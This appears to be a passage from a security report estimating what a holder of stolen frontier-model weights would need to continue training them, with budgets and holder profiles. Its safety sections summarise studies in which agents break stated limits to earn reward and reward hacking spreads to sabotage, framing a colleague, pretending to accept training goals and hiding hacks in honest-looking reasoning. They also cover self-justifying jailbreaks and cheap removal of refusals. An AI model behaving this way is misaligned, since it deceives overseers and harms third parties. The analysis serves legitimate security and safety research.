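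The other concern is that earlier reinforcement learning may have narrowed the model's range of answers. Researchers test for this by comparing the average score with best-of-K, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in *K* attempts. Suppose a model solves each of ten tasks 30% of the time. Its average score is 30%, and its expected best-of-8 score is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. If training then makes it solve six of the tasks every time and the other four never, its average doubles to 60%, but its best-of-8 score falls to 60%. The model can then learn nothing more from these tasks, because its attempts at each one either all succeed or all fail.

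Several studies that Cursor cites found that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more consistent at what it could already do. In Composer 2's training, however, both average and best-of-K scores rose steadily on tasks kept out of the training set. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, interprets this as a sign that the model was learning new ways to solve problems. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to continue training, but Composer 2 had just been through continued pretraining, which Cassano described as widening the range of behaviour that reinforcement learning then sharpens. Someone holding a stolen checkpoint might need the same stage to widen its range of behaviour, and would then need a large collection of good text as well as tasks. No one has published an experiment that tries this on a closed frontier model.

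### What the companies had that a thief may lack

| Advantage | Cursor | Prime Intellect | Holder of stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published architecture | Yes | Yes | Only if the design is public or the theft included the code |
| Right to use the weights | Yes, through a commercial partnership | Yes, an open release | No |
| Outside partners | Fireworks for generation, Colfax for GPU code | Contributors of public environments | Only those who don't ask, or don't mind |
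| Product data | Coding sessions and user reactions | Not needed | Only from the holder's own product |
| Earlier experience | Composer 1 and 1.5 | Its own training and sandbox software | Depends on the staff |

The right to use the weights mattered mainly because it gave Cursor access to partners. Willison (2026) reproduces a statement by Moonshot that Cursor used K2.5 through Fireworks' hosted platform under an authorised commercial agreement. Moonshot's role seems to have ended there, since neither company describes Moonshot's engineers helping with the training. Fireworks did much more, but it also held complete copies of the model, and a thief could hardly risk letting a partner do that.

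INTELLECT-3 suggests that product data and a specialist partner are not essential for reasoning and short programming problems. Both probably matter more for agents, since Cursor's tasks, tools and tests all came from a product that people were already using. It is harder to assess how much experience matters. Cursor has described the numerical faults that made its runs diverge, so others can avoid them, but an unfamiliar model will probably have others.

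### Why Cursor moved to a new base

When Cursor released Composer 2.5, it was already training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computation. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that the model is about the size of Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT models. The model appears to be Grok 4.5, which SpaceXAI released in July 2026 and which Cursor describes as its first model trained with SpaceXAI. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor the following month (Cursor, 2026).

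Composer 2.5 had just made large gains with K2.5 as its base, so the move doesn't show that K2.5 had stopped improving. Cassano had also said before then that Cursor hoped to replace the open base with its own model. Cursor had begun with reinforcement learning because that was the fastest way to give users something useful, and it planned to work back towards pretraining. The partnership also gave it access to computing power equal to a million H100s, which made pretraining far more practical.

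Even so, Cursor's explanations point to limits. Cassano compared a model's weights to a storage drive with a fixed capacity, and said that Composer did well for its size because Cursor devoted all that capacity to software engineering. For Grok 4.5, Cursor deliberately used broader training data, adding research papers and other knowledge work. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives results only for software work, so it's unclear how much of K2.5's other ability Cursor gave up.

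A holder of stolen weights could specialise the model in the same way, and a larger frontier model would offer more scope for this. But the holder would be tied to the stolen model's size and design while the original developer moved on to new models. Going by Cursor's plans, building a substantially larger replacement could take ten times as much computation as even an extensive programme of further training, and the stolen weights would save little of that computation.

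## Safety behaviour when training continues without the developer's safety training

Cursor and Prime Intellect mostly published results for coding, mathematics and reasoning. Further training can also change how a model responds to harmful requests, whether it reports its work honestly, and whether it respects limits on its actions. A developer can test for these changes and train against them. Someone with stolen weights would not have the developer's safety data or tests.

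### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

Some of the safeguards on a closed model run on the developer's servers. Filters check requests and answers, monitoring software looks for accounts that misuse the model, and rate limits restrict each customer's use. A thief who copies the weights gets none of these. Even when a developer supplies filters with an open model, users can trivially disable them, as Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

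The developer of a closed model can also withdraw a faulty version, but cannot withdraw or repair a stolen copy. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

The remaining safeguards are behaviours that the model learned in training, so they travel with the weights.

| Safeguard | Where it is | After a theft |
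|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Developer's servers | Missing, unless the holder builds new ones |
| Account monitoring and rate limits | Developer's servers | Missing |
| Withdrawal or repair of a faulty model | Developer's control over its copies | Doesn't reach the stolen copy |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Weights | Present at first, but training can change it |
| Honest reports about the work | Weights | Same |
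| Restraint in using tools | Weights | Same |

### How training on tasks can make a model less cautious

Refusals rarely come up in reinforcement learning on mathematics or code because the tasks don't require them, so the rewards neither encourage nor discourage refusing. But the training changes the same weights that produce refusals, so refusal behaviour can still change as a side effect.

Training weakens caution more directly when caution prevents the model from finishing a task. Suppose an agent is tidying a folder and normally asks before deleting a file. The training sandbox has no user to answer, so a rollout that stops to ask fails. If two of eight rollouts delete the file without asking and pass, each has an advantage of 0.75, while the six that fail each have −0.25. The trainer then makes deleting without asking more likely, although nobody intended to teach this.

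Many developers penalise drift away from the starting model, which should slow such changes. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) calculate where training with this penalty would end if it worked perfectly. The new probability of each kind of response is proportional to

old probability × e^(average reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the agent originally asks 95% of the time, and that asking earns 0 while deleting earns 1. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the weight of deleting by about 7.4, so the agent asks only 72% of the time. With β = 0.1, it multiplies the weight by about 22,000, and the agent almost never asks. But if both responses earn the same reward, the agent still asks 95% of the time, whatever the value of β.

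Cho and colleagues argue that refusals usually survive for this last reason. A reward for correct mathematics doesn't depend on how the model answers a harmful request, so training on it doesn't push the model to stop refusing. They also derive an upper limit on the change when the rewards do conflict with safety. However, in their own training runs they set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.001 or less. With a penalty that weak, the limit can exceed 100%, so it doesn't rule out any amount of change. Their theory therefore suggests that refusals survive because the rewards don't favour dropping them, rather than because of the penalty.

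The theory also treats each request separately. In a real network, training on one kind of request can change the answers to another, so the question needs experiments.

### What happens to refusals

Cho and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 1,418 unsafe requests from five collections. A classifier judged whether each answer was harmful. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning but rose by about 25 points after supervised fine-tuning on examples of reasoning.

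The results for individual models are less reassuring than the average. The table combines the five collections, weighting each by its number of requests.

| Starting model | Further training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, instruction-tuned | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| 7B, instruction-tuned | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
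| 7B, instruction-tuned | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| 7B, pretrained only | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| 7B, specialised in mathematics | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.1% |
| 7B, specialised in mathematics | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| 32B, instruction-tuned | Supervised fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
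| 32B, instruction-tuned | Supervised fine-tuning (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The average improved only because of two runs on a mathematics model that already gave harmful answers to most of the requests. In the other four reinforcement learning runs, the share of harmful answers rose by up to 4 percentage points. The largest rise was in the model that had refused most reliably, which is also the most like a stolen frontier model. These rises are much smaller than those from supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning seems to weaken refusals less, but the results suggest that it still weakens them slightly.

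Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found far more damage. They gave 313 harmful requests to models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests before reasoning training and to 60% to 95% afterwards. Many of the models justified answering by inventing an innocent purpose for the request, for example by assuming that someone asking how to steal card details was a security tester. This kind of reasoning accompanied 20% to 60% of the harmful answers.

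The models could still recognise harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them to label the same requests, the models correctly marked 95% to 99% as unsafe. Measurements inside one 7-billion-parameter model suggested that training had made it more compliant in general, and that each invented excuse lowered its internal estimate of how harmful the request was.

The type of training explains part of the disagreement. Both teams found that models from the s1.1 series, which learned reasoning through supervised fine-tuning, became less safe. But Yong and Bach also tested the UniReason and Nemotron models, which had only reinforcement learning and should have kept refusing harmful requests under Cho and colleagues' theory. Yong and Bach counted even mildly harmful answers, while the other team's classifier counted only unambiguously harmful ones. This difference can't explain much of the increase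 in harmful answers, because Yong and Bach applied the same standard to the original models, which passed. The effect of reinforcement learning probably depends on the starting model, the tasks and the amount of training, and the two teams didn't match any of these.

The damage may be easy to repair. When Yong and Bach added 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training data of one 7-billion-parameter model, it refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability. If this also works on much larger models, a holder who wanted to preserve refusals could do so with little effort.

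### Agents that break limits to finish the job

A model can keep refusing harmful requests while becoming more likely to use tools harmfully. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, trained Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer questions by searching. In ordinary use, the trained models' refusal rates stayed within about one point of the originals'. But the trained models made harmful searches more readily than the originals when the team tested tool use more directly.

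Yang and colleagues think this happened because training rewarded queries that closely matched the question, whereas the original models often replaced a harmful query with a harmless one. The effect was larger with GRPO than with PPO, possibly because GRPO gives every token in a successful rollout the same credit. Adding a penalty based on signs of harmful searching inside the model restored the original level of safety within 200 training steps. The penalty required little extra computation and didn't reduce accuracy.

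In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) studied agents that break rules clearly stated in their instructions. In one set of tasks, an agent must complete jobs while sending no more than a set number of requests to an outside service. It can do acceptable work within the limit, but the software lets it exceed the limit, and doing so earns a higher reward. The reward doesn't account for the limit, though the verifier isn't faulty in the usual sense, because the extra work is real.

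Shen trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without a penalty for breaking the rules, then gave each version 48 attempts under a tight limit and 48 under a looser one.

| | Before training | Trained on task reward only | Trained with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the tight limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Work completed under the tight limit, out of 1 | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
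| Work completed under the looser limit, out of 1 | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Training on the task reward alone made the model better at the work and much more likely to break the rules. The training team would see the improvement but would miss the rule-breaking unless it checked for it. With the penalty, the model obeyed the limit far more often and still did much better than the original model when the rules allowed more requests.

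The penalty works only if it is larger than the gain from breaking the rule. If the best permitted rollout earns 0.7 and the best forbidden one earns 1, the penalty must be more than 0.3. Shen used a penalty of 1. Applying it to a model that had already learned to break the rules reduced violations but didn't eliminate them, so it seems better to include the penalty from the start.

A model can learn to break rules even when only some of its training tasks reward it. In another experiment, Shen trained a model on a mix of tasks, a quarter of which offered a profitable violation. Early in training, the model made such violations in 18.8% of attempts, compared with 81.3% for a model trained only on tasks that offered one. After 128 updates, the rate for the model trained on the mix had reached 97.9%.

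The trained behaviour also carried over to new kinds of work. In one example, the owner of a project cancels an approval after the agent has finished the work. The model trained only on task reward published the work under the old approval, while the model trained with the penalty obtained a new approval. Over 32 tasks in which the rules changed partway through, the model trained with the penalty finished without a violation 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the model trained only on task reward. Both did all the required work, so they would have scored equally on a test of the finished product alone.

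### Whether reward hacking spreads to other misconduct

A model that learns to hack rewards could also learn to deceive or sabotage elsewhere. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of this possibility using coding environments from its production training. Golechha, Black and Bloom describe the design in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Anthropic first gave models information about possible hacks, either in their prompts or through training on invented documents. It then ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks where those hacks were possible.

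The models that learned to exploit the faults also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists results including sabotage, cooperation with malicious people, and pretending to accept training goals. It also lists three remedies that worked for Anthropic: preventing the hacks, adding varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the hack is allowed, so that using it is no longer disobedience.

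OpenAI had found a similar effect earlier that year. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of the company's o3-mini model that learned to cheat on unit tests during reinforcement learning. As training continued, it became more deceptive about its use of tools and more likely to sabotage oversight. Both behaviours became less common in a comparison model, which suggests that the cheating caused the increase, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

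In March 2026, Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's experiment with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. All four learned to hack when the prompt described the faults, even though it also said not to exploit them. When the models learned about the faults only from invented documents, the two Olmo models learned to hack and the two GPT-OSS models didn't.

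Broader misconduct was much less consistent. Among the Olmo models that learned from documents, the overall misconduct score ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Most of this came from one test that gave the model a chance to frame a colleague, where the rate reached 65% in one run. The GPT-OSS model with 120 billion parameters showed little increase when it learned about the hacks from its prompt. These rates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because Golechha and colleagues dropped two of the original tests and counted only clearly malicious answers. The old scoring had counted some confused or garbled text as misconduct.

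In June 2026, Yudelson and Ivanov reported an experiment closer to what a holder of stolen weights might do by accident. They trained Kimi K2.5 (the model behind Cursor's Composer 2) and the larger GPT-OSS model on many faulty coding environments without telling the models about the faults. Both models learned to exploit the faults and used some of the same tricks in new environments. But their scores on Anthropic's tests of misconduct stayed around zero, except on one test that Kimi had also sometimes failed before this training.

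Yudelson and Ivanov tried to strengthen the effect by telling the GPT-OSS model, partway through training, that reward hacking was evil and that it must never do it. The rate of hacking fell briefly and then recovered. The model never mentioned the instruction in its reasoning, and its behaviour elsewhere barely changed. An instruction in the prompt is therefore a poor defence when training rewards the model for ignoring it.

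The two teams disagree about how the variety of hacks affects misconduct. Golechha and colleagues suspect that a few simple hacks are easy to memorise, and that greater variety would teach a model to seek reward in general and lead to more misconduct. Yudelson and Ivanov used more variety and saw less misconduct. They suggest that their models learned separate tricks instead of a general habit of cheating.

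The invented documents may matter more. Golechha and colleagues found that the documents alone raised misconduct in two of their four models before any reinforcement learning. Someone holding stolen weights would have no reason to add such documents, but a recent frontier model's pretraining data may already include a great deal about reward hacking. The small open models may also represent their own character only weakly, so learning to cheat might change that representation less than it would in a frontier model.

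Attempts to limit drift can also have a drawback. In two of their comparisons, Golechha and colleagues found more misleading reasoning when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was stronger. The model wrote as though it were solving the problem honestly and then used a hack. They didn't run enough experiments to be sure that the penalty was the cause. If the effect is real, a penalty that a holder added to preserve safe behaviour could make hacking harder to notice.

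### Safeguards meant to survive further training

Anyone able to train a model can deliberately remove its refusals. Researchers have tried to make this harder by training models to resist later changes, but Casper and colleagues conclude that the resistance doesn't last long. Hostile fine-tuning usually defeats ordinary safety training within dozens of steps. Researchers who develop resistant methods often claim that their methods withstand thousands of training examples, but in tests by other researchers, the best have lasted only several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

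Making a model resist fine-tuning for ten times as long might still make little difference to someone who has the stolen weights and can train a frontier model. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. That estimate is for models much smaller than a frontier model, but fine-tuning the stolen model would still take little work compared with a full reinforcement learning run.

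Removing dangerous material before pretraining seems to hold up better under further training than refusals do, because the model never learns the material. Filtering out a whole scientific field, such as the biology relevant to weapons, has worked in some experiments. It works less well for narrow topics, and it can't replace refusals, because a model may need little specialist knowledge to comply with a harmful request. A filtered model can also use dangerous information in documents that someone gives it. Developers of closed models may have had less reason to filter their training data thoroughly, since they expected to rely on refusals and server-side filters.

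OpenAI examined the risk of hostile fine-tuning before it released the open-weight gpt-oss in 2025. According to Casper and colleagues, gpt-oss was still the only frontier open-weight model with published results from such tests in early 2026. The OpenAI study found that one way of filtering the training data was ineffective for this model. These tests measure what a model can do after its refusals are gone. Developers of closed models could use the same approach to estimate the harm from a theft, since a model's score with its safeguards working is a poor measure of what a thief could do with it.

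### A less reliable agent for the holder

A holder who wanted only a capable coding agent would still have reason to value trained restraint. An agent without it might waste the holder's time by faking test results, waste money by ignoring spending limits, damage the holder's own systems, or attract attention by attacking someone else's. The holder could prevent some of this by copying Shen's penalty, but each environment would then need to record violations as well as results. That would make environments more work to build, and the penalty still couldn't cover rules that nobody thought to write down.

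After incidents in cybersecurity testing in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, and is repairing or removing environments that encourage misconduct. It also expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance. A holder of stolen weights, with new environments and a smaller safety team, would probably miss more problems than Anthropic does.

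The experiments with small models could overstate or understate how much safety behaviour a frontier model would lose. A frontier model has usually had more safety training, so its refusals may be harder to dislodge, and Shen expects stronger models to start out safer. But frontier training is far longer. Shen's run of 128 updates used 2,048 rollouts, half as many as NVIDIA used in a single step. A stronger model might also find subtler ways to break rules, and Shen didn't test whether the problem grows with size. The results from OpenAI and Anthropic show that misconduct can spread in more capable models, but the Kimi K2.5 result shows that it doesn't always, even at a trillion parameters.

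The main problem for everyone else is that the holder of the stolen weights would benefit from only some of the safeguards. The holder would want an agent that reports honestly and obeys its operator, and could train for both. Refusing to help with an attack on a third party protects other people, so a hostile holder would have no reason to preserve that behaviour. The original developer couldn't monitor such use or correct the model. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently, which might let the developer identify the stolen model, but only after the theft and only if it could examine the holder's version.

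## What different holders of stolen weights would have to add

The work needed to keep training a stolen model would depend on the holder's money, machines and staff, and some holders would have little reason to train it. Four cases cover most holders: a criminal group, a company with a modest cluster, a state agency that has never trained a large model, and a lab that already trains models with a trillion parameters.

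An attacker's ability to steal weights is weak evidence that it can train them. The American research organisation RAND (2024) sorted attackers into five categories by the resources behind their operations, with highly resourced state operations at the top. An intelligence agency could belong in the top category without employing anyone who has run a large reinforcement learning job.

### A lower bound on computing

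Prime Intellect's speed test of prime-rl on GLM-5 is the best public basis for an estimate. With its 224 H200 GPUs and five minutes a step, 1,000 steps would need

224 × (5 / 60) × 1,000 ≈ 18,700 GPU-hours

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a rental price of $6.88 an hour for an H200 in late November. At that price, the 1,000 steps would cost about $128,000, or about 50 cents for each of the 256,000 rollouts. They would take three and a half days.

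The rental price could easily change before a holder was ready to train. The H200's rose 14.7% in one week. An H100 was cheaper, at $2.95 an hour, but it has less memory, so the holder would need more of them. Advertised prices can also be well above what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median advertised price of $3.53 for the H100 in mid-October. A holder who wanted to avoid questions would have fewer providers to choose from and might pay the advertised price.

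A less experienced team would probably get less out of the same hardware. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, 256 H200s produced 1.95 usable rollouts a second from a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. A step of 512 rollouts therefore took about 263 seconds, or 18.7 GPU-hours. A step in the GLM-5 test took the same number of GPU-hours for half as many rollouts, but GLM-5 is more than three times the size of the Qwen model and its token limit was four times as high. The trainer in Chen and colleagues' experiment reached 10.5% of its GPUs' theoretical computing speed, even though Prime Intellect had supplied the settings. Many of the team's other runs failed because of sandbox faults, often after using much of their GPU time.

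### From one run to a training programme

Larger published runs show roughly how far costs rise above the minimum. The table prices them at the November rental rates, regardless of what their developers paid.

| Run | GPU-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, small LoRA run by LMSYS | 768 | $8,300 |
| Qwen, 122 billion parameters, a post-training task from OpenRSI, an open research project | 20,864 | $62,000 |
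| GLM-5, 1,000 steps at prime-rl's speed | 18,700 | $128,000 |
| RollArt's week-long run on 3,000 GPUs | 504,000 | $3.5 million |
| INTELLECT-3, whole project | Up to 740,000 | $5.1 million |
| As many rollouts as K3 had sandboxes, at GLM-5's cost per rollout | 3.7 million | $26 million |

The last row is the closest to a frontier run, but it is only a rough guide. Moonshot used some of K3's 51.2 million sandboxes for evaluation, which makes the estimate too high. But K3 is more than three times the size of GLM-5 and its rollouts could be much longer, so each rollout probably cost more than 50 cents.

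Mechanize estimates much higher computing costs, at $240 million for 100,000 tasks. At 50 cents a rollout, that would pay for about 4,800 attempts at each task. Frontier developers may attempt each task that many times, perhaps over several training runs, or their rollouts may cost much more than GLM-5's.

Sandboxes add little to the cost. At Amazon's usual allocation per sandbox, 256 simultaneous rollouts need 512 virtual cores and about 2 terabytes of memory, which a few large servers could supply. A batch of 32,000, the largest that DeepSeek's jobs request, would need 125 times as much.

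Staff are a bigger expense, at least for small runs. Ten engineers at $500,000 a year, the most that Mechanize offers, would cost $5 million, or 39 times the GPU bill for 1,000 steps. The engineers might also lack the outside help that legitimate teams rely on. Chen and colleagues thank 12 people from the teams behind their software and sandboxes. A holder could ask the same people about an open model, but not about faults that appeared only in the stolen one.

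These figures allow rough budgets for two programmes. The budget for the specialised programme assumes ten runs of 1,000 steps, 5,000 purchased tasks and ten engineers. The budget for the frontier-scale programme assumes 100,000 tasks and 50 engineers.

| One year of work | Specialised programme | Frontier-scale programme |
|---|---|---|
| GPU time | $1.3 million | $26 million to $240 million |
| Sandboxes, at 1.7% to 4.0% of GPU time | Under $0.1 million | $0.4 million to $10 million |
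| Tasks, at $200 to $2,000 each | $1 million to $10 million | $20 million to $200 million |
| Engineers, at $500,000 each | $5 million | $25 million |
| Total | About $7 million to $16 million | About $71 million to $475 million |

Even the highest total is small for a leading developer. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That figure presumably includes pretraining and serving customers, so it doesn't measure the cost of post-training. But it suggests that a state or a large company could find the money more easily than the people and the tasks.

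### What each holder has, could rent and would have to build

| | Criminal group | Company with 256 GPUs | State agency without a model lab | Trillion-parameter lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | Must rent | Has enough for small runs | Can buy or requisition, if chips are available | Has them, though perhaps too few |
| Training software | Public, but must adapt it | Public, but must adapt it | Public, but must hire people to adapt it | Has it, but must add the stolen architecture |
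| Sandboxes | Can rent or run a few | Can rent or run thousands | Must build private ones | Has them |
| Tasks and verifiers | Public sets and its own narrow tasks | Its own product data, plus purchases | Its own specialists' work, plus discreet purchases | Has them, but must measure their difficulty again |
| Experience of large runs | None | Little | None | Yes |

A criminal group as rich as the largest ransomware gangs could probably afford the specialised programme, but it would struggle to run one. Every service it rented would require an account that someone may examine. When Chen and colleagues tried to run 960 rollouts at once, some sandboxes took an hour to start and others failed. The cause was a limit on their account with Modal, which raised it when they asked. A criminal group making the same request might have to explain what it was doing. The group could manage a small LoRA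 run, which might make the model better at a narrow job but wouldn't keep it at the frontier.

The company's main problem is time. A cluster of 256 H200s could complete the 1,000 GLM-5 steps in about three days, and work on the scale of INTELLECT-3 in four months. The 3.7 million GPU-hours in the K3 estimate would take it about 20 months. The company could rent more machines, but that would mean putting stolen weights on someone else's computers. Its advantage is that it may already have customers whose work can supply tasks, as Cursor's did.

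A state agency has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It can pay for a large cluster and keep it secret, and its own analysts, linguists or engineers could write tasks that no supplier sells. But it would have to recruit people who have trained large models, and most of them work for AI developers. If the state can simply order a domestic lab to do the work, the agency's weaknesses matter much less.

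Only the trillion-parameter lab has nearly everything. It would mostly need to write a trainer for the stolen architecture, match that trainer to the inference engine, and find out which of its existing tasks the stolen model can't solve. Judging by the month Applied Compute spent with K3, a lab working from stolen inference code might need two or three months.

The lab could also avoid writing the trainer by using the stolen model as a teacher for its own model, as DeepSeek did with its specialist models for V4. The lab would only have to run the stolen model, not train it, and could keep its own architecture. This would be harder if the two models divided text into tokens differently. The lab's model would also have to be large enough to absorb the stolen model's knowledge.

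Computing power may be such a lab's scarcest resource. According to a November headline on EconoTimes, American limits on advanced computing could delay models from Z.ai and Moonshot. Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected that month, might not appear until 2027. Both companies already have the software and experience to train very large models, so stolen weights would mainly save them the cost of pretraining.

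### Are the weights the main prize?

RAND's report calls weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company because using a model takes far less than making one. To produce the weights, an attacker would need computing power, training data and algorithms. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights needs only the architecture, which they may be able to infer, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND puts the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

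Sella Nevo, whose team wrote the report, went further in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. Nevo described the remaining requirements, such as machine learning expertise, as "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights. A theft could put an attacker years ahead of where they would otherwise have been.

Banerjee is more sceptical in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post about attackers' motives. The weights reveal the architecture but little else about how the developer made the model, so a thief would learn little about AI research from them. They are also worth less if open models are only a couple of months behind. Selling access to the stolen model would be unprofitable, because the original developer has more GPUs and lower costs, and could recognise its own model, for example by training it beforehand to respond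 in a particular way to a secret phrase.

Banerjee makes an exception for a model trained on its developer's internal documents, because such a model might reveal trade secrets when asked. A reader of the post doubted that current models know much about their own training. Banerjee also points out that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the secrets too.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because RAND was mainly concerned with what an attacker could do with the model as it is. RAND's argument is convincing for a criminal group that wants help with fraud or hacking, since the group needs the weights and some rented GPUs, and further training is optional. The GPUs would still be a significant expense for a small gang. Running a model as large as K3 on the recommended minimum of 64 accelerators would cost about $317,000 a month at H200 prices.

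The sceptics' argument is much stronger for the company, which can lawfully download a strong open model and improve it, as Cursor did. Stolen weights would give it a better starting point, but it would still need the tasks, the computing power and the staff. It could also hardly sell the resulting product in public without risking discovery.

If the state agency wants to use the model for spying or cyberattacks, the weights are most of what it needs. If it wants a model that keeps pace with the frontier, the weights save it the largest single expense, but it still needs a team with several years of experience handling failed runs. Building that team would take longer than buying a cluster.

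The lab would gain the most from continuing to train the stolen model, though it would learn the least from rebuilding the training infrastructure. Banerjee thinks the most valuable target is an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, because a lagging country could use it to catch up. Such a model would help the lab develop its own next model even if the lab never trained the stolen one further.

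RAND's report is also from 2024, when reinforcement learning was a much smaller part of training. It left training data and source code outside its scope, partly because weights are easier to protect than either, and noted that developers often scrape their data from public sources or buy it from commercial sellers. That describes pretraining text well, but it is less true of reinforcement learning environments that a developer built from its own users' failures or bought under exclusive contracts.

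An attacker who could steal each new version of a model would have little need to run reinforcement learning at frontier scale, because the original developer would be doing it for them. Further training therefore matters most to a holder who can't repeat the theft. Banerjee suggests that a theft would lead developers to tighten their security, so an attacker might get only one chance, but also thinks it possible that they would get many.

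### Help from the stolen model itself

A stolen frontier model could do much of the missing engineering, but not unsupervised. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), estimates that the company's agents succeed without human help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code to run and serve models. Writing that code is closer to building an inference engine or connecting it to a trainer. With a person involved, the model can help substantially. In a pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people trying to speed up a fine-tuning script with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6.

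Inventing new training methods seems to be harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to devise a method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 made no real improvement, though both overstated their results. Models that already knew the method did better but still fell short. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) had more success by automatically testing large numbers of model-written ideas. The best one scored 69.4% on a post-training task, compared with 48.0% for ordinary GRPO. A holder could mostly copy published methods, so the failure to invent new ones matters less than the engineering results. The overstated results matter more, because a holder would need someone with enough experience to doubt a good result to check the model's work.

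### How long a stolen checkpoint stays worth training

A stolen model can become outdated while its holder is still building a system to train it. Newer frontier models came out while Owen and Bye were still finishing their study. In March 2026, agents at OpenAI completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and in October they completed 46%. Some of that increase may have come from changes in which tasks researchers gave them. Even so, someone who stole a model in March and spent seven months building a training system would probably have found the model well behind newer ones by the time they could start training it.

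For most holders, the more useful comparison is with open models, because anyone can train those instead. Suppose the stolen checkpoint is *L* months ahead of the best open model on the day of the theft, and the holder needs *D* months to get the training system working. When training begins, the advantage of using the stolen checkpoint is roughly

remaining lead = L − D

Better tasks or software would make little difference, because the holder could also use them on the open model. If the stolen model were six months ahead of open models, a lab that needed two months to prepare would start with a four-month lead. A company that needed six months would start with no lead, and an agency that needed a year would do better to use a newer open model. If open models are only a couple of months behind, as Banerjee supposes, even the lab would gain very little.

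Training also takes time. The company with 256 GPUs might begin with a three-month lead and lose it during a four-month run. Its model would then be better than the stolen one but no better than what a competitor could produce from the latest open release.

The holder could keep the lead from disappearing by building the whole system before the theft and practising on open models, which is legal and would attract little attention. The delay would then be only the time needed to adapt the software to the stolen architecture. The lead could also survive if the stolen model were unreleased, because such a model would start with a longer lead than one that customers had been using for months.

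Limits on computing power can both help and hinder holders of stolen weights. EconoTimes reported that the gap between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to a year or more. If open models improve more slowly, a stolen checkpoint stays ahead of them for longer, which gives an agency or company more time to rebuild. The same limits would make it harder for a holder in China to get the GPUs it needs for training.

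None of this applies to a holder whose stolen model can already do what they wanted it for. Nevo's main worry was that someone might use a stolen model to do something terrible, and the release of a better model a few months later wouldn't prevent that.
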